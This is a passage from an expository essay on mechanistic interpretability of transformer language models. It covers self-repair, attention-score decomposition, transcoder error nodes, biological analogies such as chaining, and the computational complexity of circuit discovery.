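Researchers found self-repair in many later heads, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, the model recovered more than it had lost and predicted the right token more strongly than before. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor.

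Some of the compensation doesn't come from any other head or MLP. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the final layer normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

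If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in the scaling factor therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair, though they treat this as a rough guide.

Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output in the intact model. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small drop accurately measures the head's net effect. With a true backup, the head contributes its full amount until someone removes it. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to compare the later components before and after the removal.

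Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can often work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even when a search underestimates them. The search is more likely to misclassify components near the threshold. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization factor fixed, avoiding replacement with zeros, and patching paths instead of whole components. In the invented example, path patching from A to the logits would freeze the backup head and show A's full contribution of 3. But it would not reveal the backup head. Wang and colleagues found such heads only by searching again after the removal.

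Self-repair can occur when a researcher removes components, so it can affect a trace in either direction. It isn't triggered by a forward trace that only reads activations from an ordinary run, or by a backward trace that uses direct logit attribution. For example, if a researcher suppresses a "Colosseum" feature to see what it affects downstream, a backup head may become more active. She might then conclude that the feature normally inhibits that head, when the head is only compensating for the missing contribution.

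Cancellation between layers in ordinary runs also complicates a forward trace. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two outputs pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the outputs are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the strength of the next layer's correction changed to match.

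Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer completely cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller set. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. A researcher who follows a feature forward from layer 10 may therefore be following something that layer 11 removes, so she needs to check that it survives. A backward trace is less prone to this problem because it follows only what affects the output. This cancellation is absent from GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on circuits.

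### Attention patterns

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they can leave out the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a prompt of two sentences. In the first, the narrator recalls how much they loved visiting Aunt Sally. The second is about times when they felt sad and breaks off after the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting".

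A researcher tracing backward reaches "Sally" and finds no edge from there to whatever made the head attend to it. A researcher tracing forward from the final "Aunt" misses one of that token's main effects, which is on the query that selects "Sally", because the graph has no edges for effects on queries. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have little influence on the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

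Path patching can show which heads affect a query, but not which of the properties they write matter. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, find these properties by splitting the attention score. Before a head scales its scores into weights, each score depends on the residual stream at two positions. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

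score = x · W · y = Σ a_i b_j (f_i · W · g_j)

Here x is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, y is the stream at the position it may read from, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Feature i has activation a_i and vector f_i in the first stream, and feature j has activation b_j and vector g_j in the second. The sum runs over every pair. With invented numbers, a head's score for attending from the final "Aunt" to "Sally" might split into:

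| Feature at "Aunt" | "First name" at "Sally" | "Name of an aunt" at "Sally" |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 1.2 | 4 |
| "Sadness" | 0 | −0.2 |

The total is 5, and the pair "Aunt" and "name of an aunt" contributes 4 of that. The researcher now has two features to trace further, one at each position, as well as the information the head carried across. In practice, the split also includes terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture.

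Ge and colleagues first trace the information that attention heads carry, working backward from the output with attention held fixed. To explain why the heads attend where they do, they then choose the attention scores that matter, split them into contributions from pairs of features, and trace those features further upstream. In one case, GPT-2 small has already seen "WebM" and reaches a second "Web". A feature that promotes "M" gets most of its input from the first "M", mainly through head 5.1. That head attends to the first "M" because a "Web" feature at the current position matches a feature that marks the earlier "M" as following "Web". That second feature comes mostly from head 2.2, one of the previous token heads that Wang and colleagues had found.

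To do the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 10 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers could take 100,000 routes that use one head in each layer. They avoided this by using features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and no chain is longer than one head.

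For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found that the relevant heads attend partly to any name and partly to the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of selected heads, the model named other aunts instead. This required intervening on between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They think later heads were compensating, so self-repair can also weaken a test of why heads attend where they do.

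The banana example shows how much a graph can omit when it leaves out attention. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases, similar features on "banana" feed the later features that lead to the answer, but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

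Another limitation of splitting the score is that the attention weight depends on the scores at every position, because they compete. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and the only other token has a score of 2, which gives "Sally" 95 per cent of the weight. A pair of features that adds 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, while one that adds 3 only to the other token's score reduces the weight on "Sally" to 50 per cent. Kamath and colleagues can see such effects by inspecting every position but have no automatic way of picking out the important ones.

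ACC++, the method behind the prompt-specific circuits that Franco and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, takes this competition into account. At each head, it looks for the signals that caused the attention:

1. Choose a position the head writes to and a position it attends to.
2. Split the residual stream at the first position into the outputs of earlier components.
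3. Split each output further along directions from the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, supplies these directions in pairs, one for the query and one for the key. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove the strongest candidates one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

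The researcher repeats these steps for the position the head reads from, then for the attention of each earlier head that supplied a signal. One run of the model provides all the activations, and each removal requires recalculating only the head's attention weights. Later heads don't respond to the removal, so they can't hide its effect. If either of two signals could sustain the attention, removing one leaves the weight above the threshold, so the search removes the other too and finds both. ACDC might keep only one.

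An earlier version of the method, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), used a linear approximation of attention, which brought in many unnecessary components. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the new version reduced the average circuit from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit went from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. The smaller circuits still account for the heads' attention by the method's own test, which is a narrower claim than faithfulness, since faithfulness concerns the model's answer.

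Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from passages in which it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted those passages reliably better than it fitted random passages. The share of interpretable signals was 63 per cent in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call the descriptions suggestive because a language model also judged them.

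Some of the descriptions explain differences that a list of heads would miss. For example, they show that name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. If the correct name comes second, the head uses a signal from four heads that marks it as the second item in a pair, but if the correct name comes first, it relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In a multilingual model, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also shared many heads but often used different signals.

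ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. Attribution graphs do trace through MLPs, but they hold attention fixed. Another weakness of ACC++ is its threshold, which Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, another method from the same conference, looks for the few directions in which a head's queries and keys match, and identifies some that represent categories of meaning.

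### Unexplained remainders

The error nodes in an attribution graph, which represent what the transcoder misses, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they influence later nodes but the graph doesn't show what caused them. Suppose that in a version of the invented Colosseum graph, the "Italy" feature gets 3 of its 5 units of input from "Colosseum" and 2 from an error node. A researcher tracing backward can trace 60 per cent of the feature's input to "Colosseum" but can't trace the other 40 per cent any further than the error node.

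A researcher tracing forward from "Colosseum" never reaches the error node, because the graph has no edge leading into it. The MLP that produced the error may still have been responding to "Colosseum", in which case she would underestimate the token's effect on "Italy".

Errors can hide the part of the computation a researcher most wants to explain. Kamath and colleagues studied a model that correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that heads attend to the right option because it has "correct answer" features, which helps explain a step Lieberum and colleagues had left open in Chinchilla. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model decides that 1945 is correct, error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, and the trace ended there.

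Ge and colleagues call errors "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and remove them before looking for a circuit, although they acknowledge that errors tend to contribute to the model's performance. They also prove that, with attention held fixed, the value of any target is the sum of the contributions from nodes with no inputs, which are tokens, positions and errors, so the errors' share can be measured. If the logit of "Rome" is 10 and contributions from error nodes add up to 4, the graph leaves 40 per cent of the logit unexplained.

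The replacement model runs without error nodes, so its agreement with the original, on half the test prompts, is another measure of what is missing. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so the transcoder stands in for 17 MLPs. If each substitution independently had a 96 per cent chance of leaving the answer unchanged, all 17 would leave it unchanged with a probability of

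0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

The real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how small errors in each layer could produce a mismatch half the time. Earlier errors also alter the residual stream that each transcoder layer receives, so its input differs from the activations it was trained on.

In an attribution graph, the error nodes correct each layer's output, so this drift does not occur. But the share of a path that the researcher can explain still shrinks with every step. If features account for the same share of the input at each step, the share that remains is:

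| Explained at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A trace from either end of the model is therefore least complete at the opposite end. Working from both ends keeps each trace short, but the joined path still has the same number of steps and total loss. The table also assumes losses are evenly spread. In a real model, the transcoder might reproduce 95 per cent of a layer's output and still miss the one feature that connects "Colosseum" to "Rome".

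Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model matched the original more often when its transcoders had more features. Cross-layer transcoders also matched it more often than one-layer transcoders, and they produce shorter graphs, so losses build up over fewer steps.

Adding attention to the graph made the problem harder. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder that works across positions, and also tried describing each attention layer's output with a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs, so they used features from the residual stream at every layer instead. This gave up linear connections through the MLPs, so an edge found on one prompt may not hold on another. Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest another drawback, which is that an autoencoder describing the stream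 at one layer may pick up features that the next layer then cancels. They think transcoders that span adjacent layers have an advantage here.

Researchers can also trace circuits without replacing any part of the model. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own neurons, which leaves no transcoder error. ACC++ also works on the original model, and the contributions of all its candidate signals add up exactly to an attention head's scores. But some of those signals can still be impossible to interpret. In Gemma-2 2B, more than two thirds of the signals that ACC++ selected failed its interpretability test.

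## Whether the biological strategy carries over to networks

Biologists also ran into stages they could not identify, and several philosophers think interpretability researchers could learn from how biologists dealt with them. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake, and highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image doesn't explain it. Researchers could explain it once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

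Kästner and Crook recommend several strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition splits a behaviour into smaller functions, localization assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from its parts. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same three to neural networks. He also describes an image classifier as a mechanism in Machamer and colleagues' sense. The starting condition is a trained network with an image, the activities are the operations of its layers, and the end condition is a set of class probabilities. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest in a footnote that the discovery strategies Darden and others have codified could help interpretability researchers understand their own toolkits, and perhaps inspire new methods.

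Neither Kästner and Crook nor Rabiza lists chaining as a strategy, and it works in a different order from the strategies they do list. A researcher who decomposed the indirect object task might first guess that the model has to detect the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other one, and then look for heads that do each job. Wang and colleagues instead started with the heads that affect the logits and worked backward one stage at a time. The general case for learning from biology therefore supports chaining only indirectly.

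### What is missing in a network

Hoagland had to discover that transfer RNA existed, but a researcher studying a network already has a complete list of its components and knows every weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that she can also measure any activation exactly, change it as precisely as she likes, and repeat the experiment with identical results. They compare her to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body.

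Such a biologist would still have much to explain, and so does the network researcher, who doesn't know which components matter for a given behaviour or what their activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to propose that both exist and then look for evidence of them. When a stage of a circuit is missing, the researcher is therefore looking for the role or meaning of a component she can already observe.

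Access to every component of a network makes it much easier to find the intermediate steps. Gamow and Crick had to imagine what might lie between DNA and protein, whereas a researcher who wants to know what feeds into a name mover can test every earlier head. This access does not help much with explaining how the steps work. Nanda and colleagues had access to every neuron in the lookup of athletes' sports and still could not explain how the lookup works.

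The architecture of a transformer also supports some firm inferences. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if the activation at one token contains information about an earlier token, at least one head must have moved it there. In Darden's terms, the information is an activity signature, and a more reliable one than a peptide bond, which biochemists wrongly took as evidence of proteases. But the inference identifies only a broad kind of component. The architecture does not determine which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads moved the information.

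### Chaining and causal search

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts chaining with formal methods of causal discovery. Chaining depends on knowing what the entities and activities in a mechanism are like, whereas formal methods abstract from those details. They are used to find which variables affect which others, and can work the same way for genes, prices or neurons.

Activation patching by itself, ACDC and the gradient methods are all causal searches of this kind, since none of them uses information about what a component does. CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), also avoids the interventions that other methods make or estimate, and instead infers the connections between neurons statistically. It relies on the order in which the network computes its neurons, but not on knowledge of what they represent.

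The fixed order of a network's layers makes causal search easier than in most sciences. If two quantities in a cell rise and fall together, either could be affecting the other, or a third could be affecting both. In a transformer, a neuron in layer 9 cannot affect one in layer 5 during a single forward pass, so a researcher who finds the two correlated can rule out that direction.

Patching becomes part of chaining when a researcher uses what she knows about one component to choose what to test next. For example, head 6.9 in GPT-2 small is one of the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The layers before it contain 72 heads, and each could affect its query, keys or values, which gives 216 connections to patch. A researcher who knows that induction heads rely on earlier heads to add information about the previous token to their keys can start with the 72 connections to the keys.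 She can then run the model without patching to see which of the 72 heads attend to the previous token, and shorten the list to those.

The saving is modest because a computer can patch 216 connections quickly and gradient methods can score them all at once. Knowledge of types helps more with interpretation. Patching can show that head 4.11 affects the keys of an induction head, but the score doesn't show what 4.11 writes. The researcher can make a good guess because she knows what input an induction head needs.

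Knowledge of types can also lead a researcher to overlook things. The biochemists' schema had no role for a template, so they did not look for one. Likewise, nothing Wang and colleagues knew about name movers would have led them to expect backup heads.

A direct comparison could show how much chaining adds to causal search. Two teams would trace the same unfamiliar behaviour with the same number of model runs. One would choose components by their patching scores alone, and the other would first predict what kind of component should come before each one it had found. If the second team found no more of the important components and was no better at predicting the results of new interventions, chaining would add little beyond a convenient way to describe the results.

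### Known types of component

Molecular biologists trying to fill a gap can draw on a short list of known activities. Interpretability researchers have the beginnings of a similar list, and the induction head is its best-known entry.

Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, with each word as one token. At the position of "Lovelace", an earlier head has stored the information that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it, raising the logit for "Lovelace". This also happens with random tokens, so researchers can recognize an induction head without knowing anything about the subject of the text.

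Researchers have described several other types of head well enough to say what should come before and after them:

| Type of head | Expected before it | Expected after it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | A head that marks each position with the previous token | A higher logit for the token that came next last time |
| Mover | Heads that affect where it attends | A higher logit for the token it attends to |
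| Inhibition | Heads that detect a repeated token | Mover heads attend less to that token |
| Content gatherer | Components that process the relevant words | Mover heads attend more to the answer |

Such a list is useful only if the same types appear in new circuits. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first repeated the trace of indirect object identification and found all the types of component that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, but the negative heads behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names. The only active one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers its logit.

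They then traced a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

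Merullo and colleagues worked backward from the logits and found mover heads that copy a colour. Most of these heads also copy the name in the other task. Further back, they found three content gatherers, which resemble those in Chinchilla. These heads attend to the object's name and the word "color" in the question, and help the mover heads find the right colour. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way had no such effect. A researcher chaining backward would have expected inhibition heads instead of content gatherers, because inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the other task.

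The known type was enough to infer correctly that something must direct the mover heads, but not to identify it. Crick was similarly right that an adaptor existed but wrong about what it was. The content gatherers depend on duplicate token heads and induction heads one stage further back, and most of these heads also appear in the indirect object circuit.

Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 (78 per cent) were important for both. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also chose the second task because they thought it might require a similar process, so the figure cannot be taken as typical. They note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the indirect object circuit.

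The last experiment by Merullo and colleagues is closer to forward chaining. The inhibition heads are active on Colored Objects, but they attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they don't help the model choose. The researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave like the one for indirect objects, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The later heads also changed as the researchers expected from the indirect object circuit. This is better evidence for reusable types than the overlap is, because they could use what they had learned about inhibition heads in one task to predict a later stage in another.

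The list still has weaknesses. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that circuit discovery usually assumes each basic component performs only one operation. The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit cast doubt on this assumption, because there they help supply a position rather than the next token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that even the standard account of how induction heads work left most of the behaviour they tested unexplained. The table also lists only attention heads, although much of the computation takes place in MLPs.

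To test whether the list is good enough for chaining, researchers could fix it in advance and apply it to tasks someone else has chosen. At each step, they would write down what they expect to find upstream or downstream before patching anything. If their predictions were right much more often than predictions based on randomly assigned types, researchers could use the types to trace circuits as molecular biologists use known activities to trace mechanisms. If the predictions succeeded only on tasks that involve copying a word from the prompt, the list would cover only one family of circuits.

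### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chaining backward also assumes that the stage before a known one can be identified, but several different stages may be able to produce the same result. Suppose a small invented network receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

c = ReLU(x + y)

d = ReLU(x + y − 1)

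The network adds half of a + b to half of c − 2d and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.25. The two halves have the same values:

| x | y | a + b | c − 2d | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Either pair of neurons, a and b or c and d, is enough, because the total without the other pair is 0.5 or 0 and every answer stays right. As with the OR gate, a search that removes one neuron at a time could keep either pair, depending on where it starts. The network would seem to check for "x without y" or "y without x" if the search kept one pair, and to check for at least one input and then rule out the case with both if it kept the other.

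The same pair can also have more than one interpretation. On these four inputs, a + b could mean "exactly one input is 1" or "the difference between the inputs". A researcher can tell these apart only by trying new inputs. If x is 5 and y is 3, a + b is 2, which fits the second description, but the first doesn't cover this case.

Similar ambiguity appears in real models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* says that perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that analysing the same behaviour in different ways can produce distinct circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that circuits from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Li and Subramani also found low overlap between two search methods. However, some of these differences may come from unreliable scores rather than from the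 model having several sufficient circuits.

One way to choose between circuits is to take the smallest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for circuits of individual neurons in networks made only of MLPs. In one version of the problem, the goal is to find a circuit with no more than a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a single input. They proved that this version is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

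A network with 100 neurons, for example, has about 17 trillion sets of 10. Checking all of them may not be necessary, but no known shortcut works for every network. Using a shallower network or accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty in general. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is also NP-complete. It is even harder to find a circuit that matches the network on every possible input rather than just one. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits can look faithful on the prompts researchers test but fail on others.

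These results apply whether a researcher starts at the input or the output, since they are about the problem itself, not the order of the search. They also describe the worst case among all possible networks, so trained ones could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it.

An easier problem is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 removals. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC gives useful results because it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, even though it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit.

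Knowing the types of components might help with another hard problem, checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of components from a group. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is feasible when the group is small. Wang and colleagues' three name movers and eight backup heads make a group of 11, which has about 2,000 possible combinations. The proof concerns neurons rather than heads, but the number of combinations is the same for either. A researcher who can recognize likely backups by their type could therefore test every combination of them, which would be impossible for all 144 heads.

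Researchers could find out how much the worst case matters by solving small examples exactly. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input version can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. If the software found the smallest circuits quickly in small trained networks, and stayed fast as the networks grew, the proofs would matter less in practice. Researchers could also compare those circuits with the ones that ACDC finds.

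### Different decompositions for different purposes

Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect to find one correct way of dividing a network into parts. They point out that biologists don't assume there is one for cells or brains. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a mechanism, while another explains the same firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. A common complaint about sparse autoencoders is that a researcher's choices during training affect how many features she finds and how finely they divide the same information, which looks like a failure if the network has one true set of features.

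On this view, the best decomposition depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer might need to identify only one group of features that promotes it. To predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar prompts, the researcher would also need to know what activates those features.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, many philosophers accept that interests determine which phenomenon a scientist explains, but hold that the facts then determine what is relevant to it. The facts also make some ways of dividing a system into parts more useful than others. Herbert Simon argued that a good component is a group of parts that interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside the group. He expected evolved systems to have such components, because damage to one need not disable the rest. Whether training produces them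 in networks is an empirical question. The evidence from the weight-sparse models is mixed, since the string-closing circuit is far more separate from the rest of its network than the bracket-counting one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer as well as its output. They also argue that a model has a single ideal explanation with which others can be compared. In the invented network, an account of either pair of neurons would fail as a complete explanation because it leaves out half of what the network computes, while an account of all four would pass. A researcher using this standard still has to decide whether to describe the activations in terms of neurons, features or something larger.

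The two views are easier to reconcile when the competing accounts describe the same computation at different levels, but they conflict when the accounts predict different results for the same experiment. For example, someone who thinks the invented network depends on a and b will expect it to fail without them, but it doesn't. Researchers could test real circuits in the same way. They could use different search methods and paraphrased prompts to find several circuits for one behaviour, then use each circuit to predict the effects of interventions on new prompts. If the predictions agreed and were correct, the circuits could all be useful descriptions of one mechanism, but if they disagreed, at least one circuit would be wrong about that experiment, whatever its purpose.
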